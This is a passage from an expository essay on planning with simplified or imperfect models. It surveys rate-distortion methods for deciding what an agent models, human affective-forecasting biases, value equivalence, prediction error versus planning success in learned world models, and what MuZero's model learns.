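This can change which factory she builds. Suppose that each unit sells for 1 and each unit of capacity costs 0.6. The planner builds a capacity of 100 and expects a profit of 40. She will sell only 75 units on average, so her true expected profit is 75 − 60 = 15. A capacity of 50 would sell out every time and earn 50 − 30 = 20, so her regret is 5. The second 50 units of capacity are used only half the time and bring in less than they cost, but a model that contains only average demand cannot represent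 how often capacity goes unused.

### Deciding what to represent

An agent with limited memory or time has to leave something out of its model. Arumugam and Van Roy work out what to leave out using rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that discards detail. Distortion is the harm done by using a compressed version of the information in place of the original. It might be a difference in colour for a photograph, or a loss of value for an agent. For a given source of information and measure of distortion, the rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits an agent must store to keep average distortion at or below D.

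Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, begin with repeated choices whose consequences are immediate. Instead of always trying to identify the best action, their agent selects a target action that minimises

bits needed to identify the target + β × expected squared loss from taking it instead of the best action

where the designer sets β according to how much a loss of reward matters compared with the effort of learning.

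In a hypothetical city with 32 streets of 32 restaurants each, one street has the best restaurant, worth 10, and 31 others worth 9. Restaurants on every other street are worth nothing. A visitor who has no idea where the best restaurant is needs 10 bits of information to find it, because there are 1,024, or 2¹⁰, restaurants. Finding only the right street takes 5 bits, and the first restaurant she tries there is nearly always worth 1 less than the best. Choosing a restaurant without learning anything takes no bits, but that restaurant is usually worth 10 less than the best. Of these three targets, the street is best if β is between about 0.05 and 5.2. Below that range she should choose without learning anything, and above it she should look for the exact restaurant.

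How precise the target should be depends on how often the agent will use what it learns. Over T decisions, Arumugam and Van Roy's bound on regret is

2√(Γ·T·I) + 2Tε

Here I is the number of bits in the target, ε is its typical loss compared with the best action, and Γ is an upper bound on the agent's regret per bit learned. The regret from learning the target grows with the square root of T, while the regret from an imprecise target grows in proportion to T. A weekend visitor should therefore settle for finding the right street, while someone moving to the city should find the best restaurant. The analysis accordingly uses β = T/Γ.

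Arumugam and Van Roy compared their method with Thompson sampling on simulated problems with up to 250 options. Thompson sampling is a standard method that draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. With a low β, their agent acted almost at random, and with a high β it behaved much like Thompson sampling. With some settings in between, it found a satisfactory action sooner than Thompson sampling did, and with some it also found the best action sooner.

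Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, extend the method to decisions with delayed consequences, where the agent must choose how much of the world to model. Distortion is now the square of the largest error that the compressed model makes in a one-step Bellman calculation, over all states and over the policies and value functions of interest. (A model with no such error is "value equivalent" to the true one.) The agent learns over a series of episodes, each lasting H steps. In each episode it:

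1. works out the most economical compression of its current beliefs that keeps expected distortion within D;
2. draws a possible world from those beliefs and compresses it;
3. follows the best policy for the compressed world, and updates its beliefs with what it observes.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relate this to a remark by the economist Herbert Simon. Simon said that people can settle for a good enough decision either by finding the best solution to a simplified world or by finding an adequate solution to a more realistic one. The method takes the first route, and its regret bound shows how well the result works in the real world. Over K episodes, regret is at most

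√(Γ·K·R(D)) + 2KH√D

The first term is the reward lost in learning the compressed model, and the second is the reward lost because of what the model leaves out. If an episode has 10 steps and √D is 0.01, the omissions can reduce the reward by at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10. A designer can choose D and find out how many bits the agent needs, or she can start from the number of bits the agent can hold and use the same formula to get a guarantee for the best model of that size.

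Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the method with a world of many separate processes, in which the first can yield a reward of up to 1 per step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3 and so on. An agent that tries to learn everything keeps studying processes that hardly matter, while their agent can ignore the later ones. Small omissions can add up here too, so whether the agent can safely ignore those processes depends on their combined effect. If 1,000 processes all yield their maximum, the total is about 7.5 per step, and the last 900 account for 2.3 of it.

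The method also shows that a model needs fewer bits when it has to value fewer policies. If it has to get only the optimal action values right, the bound for a problem with a finite number of states grows with the square root of that number instead of the number itself. With 10,000 states, that is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

These results are about an idealised agent. Arumugam and Van Roy assume, but do not prove, a limit on Γ in their regret bounds for multi-step problems, and they leave open how to run the method on large problems. The agent also has to judge by its own beliefs how much value it would lose by omitting something. If the hospital's doctors were certain that the treatment never harmed anyone, merging the two groups of patients would appear to lose nothing, and the method would discard the distinction between the groups.

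## How people misjudge states they imagine

People also plan with compressed models of the world, but they choose what to leave out without using a mathematical method like Arumugam and Van Roy's. Experiments suggest they choose well when looking for a route to a goal. They choose less well when judging how good a future situation would be, because the details they leave out can make up much of its value.

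### Simplified pictures for planning

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the word "construal" for the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. They propose that people favour construals with a high value of representation:

value of representation = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is the construal, meaning the set of causes and effects that the person takes into account. C(c) is the number of them, and π_c is the plan that would be best if no other causes and effects existed. U(π_c) is that plan's utility in the real task. Suppose someone rearranging her living room plans to pull the coffee table but forgets the couch behind her. The plan works in her head, but when she carries it out she stumbles over the couch, which lowers U(π_c) and therefore the value of her construal.

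To test the theory, Ho and colleagues asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles. All the obstacles were visible, so people only had to choose which ones to think about. A program worked out the ideal construal by trying every subset of a maze's obstacles, finding the best route for each subset and scoring that route in the full maze. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles in the ideal construal.

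To test whether people remember an obstacle only because they passed it, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best one. The program's predictions again matched what 78 participants remembered when asked which of two places had held an obstacle. In two comparison groups that did no planning, 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time, and 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. Their memories did not fully account for those of the planners. In another version of the task, people uncovered hidden obstacles with a mouse and looked more often and for longer at the ones the program included.

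The experiments show that people's attention resembles the ideal, but they don't show how people achieve this. The program had to solve each maze many times to find out what it could ignore, and people presumably don't. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which builds on the theory to infer people's attentional biases from their behaviour, notes that the earlier experiments used simple settings for experimental control.

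Someone who imagines living in another city cannot see most of what her life there would contain. A maze has one goal and a clear score, but no single goal determines how good her life in the city would be. Her picture of the city may be detailed enough to plan the journey but not to decide whether to stay.

### What an imagined future leaves out

Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. Wilson and Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides them into four parts: whether the feelings will be good or bad, which emotions they will include, how intense they will be and how long they will last. *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the charity research group Happier Lives Institute, reports that people are very good at predicting whether an event will make them feel good or bad. Their usual mistake is to expect the feelings to be stronger or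 longer-lasting than they turn out to be, which psychologists call the impact bias. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (2024) lists studies that found this bias in voters, sports fans, medical patients and professors, among others.

Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists who did much of this research, trace such mistakes to four ways imagined events differ from real ones: they are unrepresentative, essentialised, truncated and stripped of context.

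Imagined events are unrepresentative because people build them from memories, and unusual events are easier to remember. *Time heals all wounds?* (2023) gives this as a reason people put too much weight on extreme cases when they forecast their feelings. A traveller who wonders how she would feel about a delayed train may think of the night she spent in a station rather than the twenty short delays she has forgotten.

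When people essentialise an event, they imagine its main features and leave out the minor ones. In an example from *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, people who imagine winning the lottery think of their new freedom but not of the tax problems or the relatives asking for money. People who imagine a serious illness think of fear and suffering but overlook the support they would receive.

Truncation is imagining the beginning of an event and neglecting what comes later. Suppose a promotion raises a woman's mood by 4 points in the first month and the effect then halves every month. Over a year, the monthly gains add up to about 8 points. If she imagines only the first month and assumes the others will be like it, she expects 48, even though her forecast for the first month is right. One reason for such errors is immune neglect, the tendency to underestimate one's ability to recover from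 bad events.

When people imagine a future event, they tend to ignore everything else that will be going on at the time, which is called focalism. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2000 study in which Wilson and others asked college football fans how a win or a loss would affect their happiness. The fans overestimated the effect, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first wrote out how they would spend the following days, including classes, meals and seeing friends, still overestimated the effect, but by less.

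Focalism requires an event to focus on. *Biased Affective Forecasting* (2020) asked people to forecast their general mood over two weeks, with no particular event in mind. Their forecasts were fairly accurate, though slightly pessimistic. People seem to know roughly how they usually feel, but to overlook this when they think about one change.

### Judging life in California

A forecast can also be wrong because people give the right facts the wrong weights. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student with similar values and interests at one of the other universities. Both groups also rated 11 aspects of life.

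The table gives the Californian rating minus the Midwestern one for some of these questions, after adjustment for demographic differences.

| Aspect of life | Difference in students' ratings of their own lives | Difference predicted by Midwesterners | Difference predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
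| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in both regions knew that Californians would like their weather more, but wrongly expected this to make Californians more satisfied with their lives. They also expected California to have much better cultural opportunities, but students living there did not report such an advantage. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that Los Angeles does offer more, but that students imagine using those opportunities more than they would.

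Schkade and Kahneman call this mistake the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole while attending to one part of it, they give that part too much weight. Two further results support their explanation. Students rated climate as more important to someone in the other region than to someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). The predicted gap in life satisfaction was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for predicted satisfaction with the climate, or with cultural opportunities. Predicted differences in job prospects or social life did not explain the gap in the same way.

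The difference in stated importance is small, so it may not account for the whole error. The study also compared different groups of students, none of whom had moved for the study, and someone who has just left a cold city may enjoy the sun more than someone who grew up with it. Equal life satisfaction also doesn't prove that the two groups felt equally good from day to day. Schkade and Kahneman think that California's advantages probably make some difference to people's experience, but that residents don't think about them when they rate their lives. If they are right, the error in the students' predictions is smaller when measured against daily experience than against overall satisfaction.

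### How much of the impact bias comes from the question

A dispute about the impact bias also centres on the choice of measure. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time after it. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event. If so, the study compares a forecast of feelings towards the event with a report of general happiness.

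One study of the 2008 American presidential election used questionnaires from 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted a happiness of about 7.5 if he won, and McCain's supporters predicted about 3. These forecasts were almost the same whether the question was about happiness in general or happiness about the result. After the election, students who reported their general happiness gave more moderate answers than the forecasts, which is the usual impact bias. The gap was about half a standard deviation for Obama's supporters and 1.4 standard deviations for McCain's. But among students who reported how happy they were about the result, McCain's supporters felt much as predicted, and Obama's felt slightly happier than predicted.

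The correlation between forecast and report was 0.89 for feelings about the election result and 0.30 for general happiness. The first correlation is high partly because Obama's supporters both expected to be and were happier about his victory than McCain's supporters.

Levine and colleagues then asked another group how they had understood the question. Of those who had just predicted how happy they would be in general after an election, 75 to 81 percent said they had taken the question to be about the election. The percentage depended on how the researchers worded the options.

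A third study followed 181 students through a psychology exam, and 140 of them got a lower grade than they had expected. Of these, the students asked the usual question had predicted a general happiness of 4.4 after such a grade but later reported 6.4. Another version of the questionnaire first asked how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, to make clear that the next question, about general happiness, was separate. Students given this version predicted 5.4 and later reported 6.0, so the clarification removed about two thirds of the bias.

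When the same students predicted their feelings about the grade itself, the average forecast of 4.3 was close to the average report of 4.0, but across all grades the correlation between individual forecasts and reports was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute this partly to the range of results that counted as "lower than expected", which ran from a slightly lower grade to a fail. An average can be accurate even when individuals make large errors, if some forecast too high and others too low.

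In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected mainly to the fifth part of Levine and colleagues' paper, which combined the results of 84 studies. They argued that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their claim, misclassified others, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects, and recorded some results in the wrong direction. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) and compared the two sides' estimates of the bias. When people reported their feelings about an event immediately, Levine and colleagues' estimate was −0.01 standard deviations and Wilson and Gilbert's was 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies. When people reported their feelings about an event later, the estimates were 0.37 and 0.53, respectively. Each of these two categories contained only seven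 studies, so a few coding decisions could change the result considerably. In both sets of figures, the bias was larger when people reported their general feelings after a delay.

One disagreement was about what counts as reporting a feeling "immediately". In an older study, people had read a newspaper article about a child's death and answered a few neutral questions before saying how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought that these readers must still have been thinking about the death. Levine and colleagues tested this by asking 94 people to predict from a summary how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their forecasts averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. In other groups, who read the full article, those who reported their feelings at once averaged 4.3, those who first answered the neutral questions averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged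 2.9. Feelings can therefore fade enough in two minutes to produce a large apparent error in the forecasts. The forecasts were also somewhat higher than the immediate reports. That difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest bias.

Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might explain why people misread the question. Levine and colleagues reported in their reply that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. In the exam study, the extra questions did not make students expect to think less about their grade.

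The election and exam studies are better evidence on this point than the combined analysis because they varied the question while keeping the event the same. They make it likely that the usual procedure exaggerates the impact bias. Some of the bias remained after the clarification, however, so the studies do not show that it is an illusion, and they cover only students and two kinds of event. A summary of later research by Lench and Levine, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, describes a similar pattern, in which people overestimate how often and how long they will have a feeling but predict its intensity much more accurately.

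Frequency and duration matter as much as intensity to the total value of an outcome. If a bad grade lowers a student's mood by 3 points whenever she thinks about it, and she thinks about it for a tenth of the week, her average mood for the week falls by 0.3 points. A forecast of a 3-point drop is correct for the moments when she is thinking about the grade, but ten times too high for the week as a whole.

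Levine and colleagues reply that average mood is often a poor basis for decisions. Years after losing a child, parents may feel much as they did before except when they think about the death, but they still have good reason to keep their other children from playing in traffic. In one study with electronic diaries, people's everyday moods were about the same a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a few months before, yet they reported intense sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. Even a perfect forecast of mood would leave out any other reasons an outcome matters.

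### Asking someone who has been there

People who have lived through a change often judge it differently from people who imagine it. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study by Loewenstein and Frederick in which one group predicted how various changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another judged how similar changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected much larger effects than the second reported. Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that bad moods outnumbered good ones, by 43 percent to 32. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods outnumbered bad ones, by 53 percent to 20.

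This suggests asking someone who has already had the experience instead of simulating it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in two experiments with undergraduates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the man, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. In the second, students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, using either information about the event or another student's reaction to it. In both experiments, people made more accurate predictions when they knew only the other person's reaction. The samples were small, with 25 and 88 people.

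Both participants and independent judges expected the information about the event to be more useful. According to Time's report on the study, people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how inaccurate these had been.

The method works because another person's reaction comes from actually having the experience, so it reflects the minor details and context that a simulation leaves out. The Happier Lives Institute similarly argues that if donors overlook some global problems because of mistaken intuitions about happiness, researchers need data on how happy people actually are to work out how serious those problems are.

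In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself. Two experiments on brief social encounters cannot support so broad a claim, and relying on other people's enjoyment should fail in several circumstances.

Other people's reports are less useful for predicting one's own enjoyment when tastes differ widely. Suppose enjoyment of an event varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point scale. One stranger's report is then typically off by 17 points (√2 × 12) as a prediction of another person's enjoyment, because both people differ from the average. The average of ten reports is typically off by 12.6 points, and no number of reports can bring the typical error below 12. Someone whose own forecasts are typically off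 by 20 points should therefore ask a stranger. But if the standard deviation is 20, a single report is typically off by 28 points and even the average of many reports is off by slightly more than 20, so she should rely on her own forecast however many people she can ask.

A report can also mislead if the two people's circumstances differ in a way that neither can see. In the earlier hospital example, a treatment helped nine patients in ten and badly harmed the tenth. A happy patient's report would not help someone in the vulnerable group. Similarly, a former employee's account of a job may no longer apply if the manager has changed.

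The people available to ask may not be typical either. Those who disliked a profession have often left it, so the ones who remain give too favourable a picture.

People describing their own lives are also subject to the focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. A Californian asked how much the sunshine adds to her happiness may therefore exaggerate. A better method is to ask people in California and elsewhere how satisfied they are with their lives, without mentioning the weather, and compare the answers.

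Finally, some situations are so new that nobody has experienced them. Schkade and Kahneman began their study to learn how well people can predict how climate change will affect the well-being of future generations. They suspect that people exaggerate this effect because they underestimate how far those generations will adapt. However, their evidence comes from students in two existing climates, and nobody can yet ask the people who will live in a changed climate.

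## Which prediction errors change decisions

A model that is accurate about most things can still mislead a planner, as it misled the students who judged life in California.

Suppose two routes to a station take 30 and 32 minutes. One model predicts 40 and 42 minutes, so it is 10 minutes out on both but ranks them correctly. A second model predicts 31.5 and 31 minutes. Its errors are only 1.5 minutes and 1 minute, but a traveller who relies on it takes the slower route. Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, is 100 for the first model and about 1.6 for the second, so the second model counts as more accurate even though it leads to the worse decision.

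Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. Programs usually learn a model by reducing its prediction error, but they use it to choose actions, and better predictions may not lead to better choices. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Lambert and colleagues, who found no reliable correlation between one-step prediction accuracy and how well a program controlled its environment.

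### Value equivalence

One response is to judge a model by the values it produces. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define two models as value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

Here T_π v is the Bellman update under the first model, meaning the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with v as the value of each next state. T̃_π v is the same update under the second model. If the first model is the true one, the second can replace it in any planning that uses only these policies and functions.

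The update depends on the expected value of the next state, so a model can be wrong about which state comes next and still give the right update if it gets that expected value right. Suppose a ferry is equally likely to reach an island at 11:00 or 13:00, and a day tripper who must leave at 18:00 values each hour there at 10. Her visit is worth either 70 or 50, which averages 60. A model in which the ferry always arrives at noon also gives 60. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain continuity conditions, a model that predicts a single outcome can always give the right expected value for a particular value function, even if the world is random.

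Now suppose she wants to catch a bus that leaves the harbour at 12:30, and catching it is worth 100 to her. Under the noon model, the ferry trip is worth 100, but she will miss the bus half the time, so the trip is actually worth 50. The model was equivalent to the truth for the earlier value function but is badly wrong for this one. Similarly, a model can omit flights to the island if no policy in Π involves flying, but it is then useless to someone considering a flight.

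Each policy or function added to the sets reduces how much the model can vary. A model with 10 states and 2 actions has 200 transition probabilities. For two policies and three value functions, all independent, Grimm and colleagues' formula gives at most 140 dimensions in which those probabilities can vary. With ten functions instead of three, it gives zero, and only the true model remains.

Learning by prediction error can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. The standard method, maximum likelihood, selects the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. If no available model is perfect, the result is a compromise across all the recorded transitions, regardless of what the agent will use the model for. Grimm and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence on simulated tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing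 a pole on a cart, and limited how complex the models could be. Planning generally worked better with the models trained for value, especially when the limits were tight.

### Equal errors in different places

The preprint *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests how much it matters which part of the state a model gets wrong. An agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid of 64 squares. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six cover things that affect the task, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The other six cover irrelevant details, such as a colour and the position of a wandering object.

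They made 48 models by adding random noise to the true rules, setting the noise separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained seven more on recorded moves. The same planner used each of the 48 artificial models and searched four steps ahead. The table shows some of the results, with errors averaged over ten simulated steps.

| Where the noise was | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
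|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers, moderate | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers, heavy | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mainly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The second and fourth models differ by less than 1 percent in total error and by 60 percentage points in success. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. In 77 pairs of models, the total errors were within 10 percent of each other. Within these pairs, the difference in relevant error almost fully accounted for the difference in success, with a correlation of 0.97.

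Some of this follows from the design. The planner uses only the relevant numbers and looks up the exact value of each predicted state, so noise in the irrelevant numbers cannot affect it. The more informative result is that total error ranked the models so poorly. Relevant errors can also be harmless below a threshold, as in the farmer's choice of crop. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest square, and noise of 0.1 squares per step did not reduce success. Noise of 0.2 reduced success to 85 percent, and noise of 0.35 reduced it to 37 percent.

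The task determines which errors matter. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which the colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard. They compared a model with noise in the colour to one with the same noise in another detail. Both succeeded 97 percent of the time on the original task. On the new task, the model with noisy colour succeeded only 82 percent of the time, although its total error was slightly lower than the other model's. Wang and colleagues call this a reversal of rankings, but the two models had tied on the original task.

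Relevant error is still an average, so it can hide a failure in a rare situation. A model trained only on random moves had so few examples of the agent picking up the key that it never learned what happens next. When the agent reached the key, the model predicted a "carrying" number of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. The model's average error on that number was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a much more successful model, because the test data also contained few pickups. Short acceptance tests can miss rare rules for the same reason.

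Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the world, but they failed to estimate relevance from data. They trained a value function on a learned model, altered one number at a time and recorded how much the value changed. This put 39 to 42 percent of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Adding even one irrelevant number, the colour, to the relevant set weakened the correlation among the 48 artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45. An agent needs good value estimates to find out which errors matter, and it needs a good model to get those estimates.

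### Planning from images

Several other 2026 preprints study models that plan from images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a predictor forecasts the latent state that a sequence of actions will lead to. The planner tries hundreds of sequences and favours those whose predicted final latent state is closest to that of a goal image.

Cheung and He continued training one such model, LeWorldModel, on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position. The first additional pass through the data cut one-step error by 32 percent and raised the success rate from 90 to 94.4 percent. Four more passes kept reducing the error, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 versions saved from the end of the first pass onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. The task becoming too easy does not explain this, because success from starting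 positions that were rare in the training data also stopped improving after the first pass, which had raised it from 80 to 89 percent.

On another task, moving between two rooms, further training cut one-step error by 93 percent, while success changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. Success measurements are noisy, and on a third task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, one unchanged model's success ranged from 58 to 84 percent depending on the random seed. The results make it unlikely that cutting one-step error reliably improves success, but small gains could have gone undetected.

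Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, offer an explanation based on which errors the candidate plans share. From each starting point, they ran 300 action sequences in the simulator and compared the real end points with the predicted ones. The error divides exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = (error shared by all candidates)² + mean squared error in the differences between them

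This is 10² + 0 for the first model of the routes to the station and 0.25² + 1.25² for the second. Only the 1.25² term puts the routes in the wrong order.

Min and colleagues tested four families of models on four tasks. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences led to a better ranking and better choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. Correcting only the shared part was not clearly better in any of the 16.

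Shared errors can still be harmful, however. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part of the error worked better on two tasks. The planner compares how far each plan ends from the goal, and shifting every end point by the same amount can change which is nearest. If one plan really ends 1 metre to the right of the goal and another ends 2 metres to the left, the first is better. But a model that places both end points 2 metres too far to the right predicts that the second plan ends exactly at the goal.

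*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi et al., 2026) therefore measures the decision-relevant residual, which is the error that remains after shifting and rescaling a model's predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible. Shifting or positively rescaling the predictions doesn't change which plan has the lowest predicted cost, so these parts of the error cannot affect the choice. If the residual is at most D for every plan, the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most 2D. Subtracting 10 minutes from the first route model's predictions leaves no residual. The second model has the routes in the wrong order, so the closest fit makes its predictions approach 31 minutes for both. D is then 1 minute, so the bound on the loss is 2 minutes, which is what the traveller loses.

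Lu and colleagues continued training two families of models on five tasks, and prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Improvement in the plans the models selected had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in the residual and 0.61 with the reduction in squared error. In two cases, one on PushT and one on the cube task, training cut squared error by 23 percent. On PushT, it also cut the residual by 19 percent and closed 57 percent of the gap between the original model's choices and choices based on the real outcomes. On the cube task, it cut the residual by 3 percent and closed 8 percent of the gap.

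Measuring the residual requires running the candidate plans, so it does not help an agent without access to real outcomes. An easier remedy is to average the scores of three separately trained versions of a model, which partly cancels the errors they do not share. Averaging the scores and also penalising disagreement between them raised success on PushT from 89.6 to 92 percent, but the average gain over nine planned comparisons was only half a point. Retraining has had limited success too. Min and colleagues tried six training objectives in 72 runs. Some objectives improved the predicted differences between actions, but the researchers could not confirm that these improved planning any more than ordinary further training did.

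Even perfect predictions lead to poor choices if the planner's measure of success is wrong. On the cube task, Min and colleagues found that the distance between latent states gave almost no information about how close the cube was to its target, even when they used the real end points instead of predicted ones. Lu and colleagues found that wrong predictions caused more bad choices than the distance measure did on every task, including this one. The two studies used different plans and tests, so the cause of the poor results on the cube task is uncertain.

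### What MuZero's model learns

DeepMind's program MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games, is the best-known example of training a model for value. For each step of an imagined sequence of moves, its model predicts the reward, the value and the moves that the program's search would favour, but not the next board position or screen. Grimm and colleagues interpret this as a form of value equivalence, and suggest that MuZero performs well because its training covers many policies and many functions.

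*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close such models come to that ideal, using 80 agents trained on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short horizons, but their errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that had produced the training data. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that this policy rarely took. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

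This limits how much an agent can improve by planning. MuZero normally focuses its search on moves that a learned policy considers promising. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and estimated values from simulated play alone, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. The guidance saves time, but it also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. The agent may therefore rate a good plan poorly, or never consider it, if the plan differs greatly from its usual behaviour.

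*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a small example of another difficulty, which random environments cause. Recast in farming terms, a season is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the farmer finds out which before she sows. One crop yields 1 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, and the other does the reverse. Her records come from years when she chose the crop at random. The true model has wet and dry seasons, while a wrong model has only average seasons, in which either crop yields ½.

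A MuZero-style loss starts before the season is known. It simulates a season, applies the recorded choice of crop and compares the simulated yield with the recorded one. The true model's simulated season matches the real one only half the time, and a mismatch gives an error of 1, so its average squared error is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½ and is always out by ½, so its average squared error is ¼. Training on this loss would therefore favour the wrong model, however many years of records the farmer had. A farmer who chooses her crop to suit the season gets a yield of 1, but the wrong model values that policy at ½.

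Voelcker and colleagues prove a related result about MuZero. In a random environment, its value estimates are generally wrong even if the model is exactly right, and the bias depends on how much the next state's value varies by chance. An alternative method, IterVAML, averages the values of the model's simulated next states before comparing them with the value of the real one. Under the farmer's best policy, wet and dry seasons are both worth 1, so the true model has no error by this measure. The wrong model values an average season at ½, so its squared error is ¼.

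### Training for value or for general accuracy

The main argument for training a model for value is that its capacity is limited, so a model that predicts every cloud in a car's video feed has less capacity left for the road. A model trained for general accuracy also has to leave things out, but what it leaves out depends on the size of the errors, not their consequences. Experiments by Grimm and colleagues show that training for general accuracy can waste capacity when the task is known and the model has to be small.

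The main argument for general accuracy is that tasks change. A model that includes both ferry times can value the day trip and the bus connection, while the noon model has to be retrained. Predicting states can also make better use of data. In another of Jiang's examples, a model wrongly assigns a reward of 100 to one sequence of actions that earns nothing. An agent that acts at random and checks only rewards will detect the error only if it happens to take that exact sequence. With two actions and 20 steps, the chance is about one in a million per attempt. Checking the predicted states would show much sooner that the model is wrong, because it also gets many ordinary transitions wrong. He and colleagues suggest that this richer feedback may help models generalise when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

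Value training therefore suits an agent with a settled goal and policies close to those in its records. If the goal may change, or the agent is looking for very different policies, training for general accuracy is safer, provided that the agent also checks its predictions of the events its decisions depend on.

A designer can also train a model for several goals at once. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model equivalent to the truth for two value functions is also equivalent for any weighted sum of them. A model that is right about both the hours on the island and the bus connection is therefore right for any traveller who cares about a mixture of the two. It may still be wrong for a traveller with a different goal, such as meeting a friend at 11:15.

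Programs often combine the two aims. Voelcker and colleagues found that IterVAML could break down completely on harder tasks unless they also trained the model to predict its next latent state. In the key-and-door world, an agent using a learned model that weighted every prediction equally reached the goal 75 percent of the time. With extra weight on key pickups and door openings, the figure was 79 percent, a difference within the margin of error. A model that dropped the irrelevant numbers altogether had the lowest relevant error of any learned model, but its simulated states drifted away from those it had trained on, and the agent reached the goal only 4 percent of the time.

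## Comparing and choosing options with a wrong model

An agent can choose between options without knowing the exact value of each, as long as it ranks them correctly. An error that affects two options equally doesn't change the difference between their values, and errors in long-term value can cancel in the same way. But an agent that searches through many options will probably find some whose errors don't cancel, and it tends to choose the ones its model overrates.

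### When errors cancel

Subtracting the exact formula for policy B's value error from the one for policy A's gives the pairwise identity:

error in (value of A − value of B) = 1/(1−γ) × (average residual under A − average residual under B)

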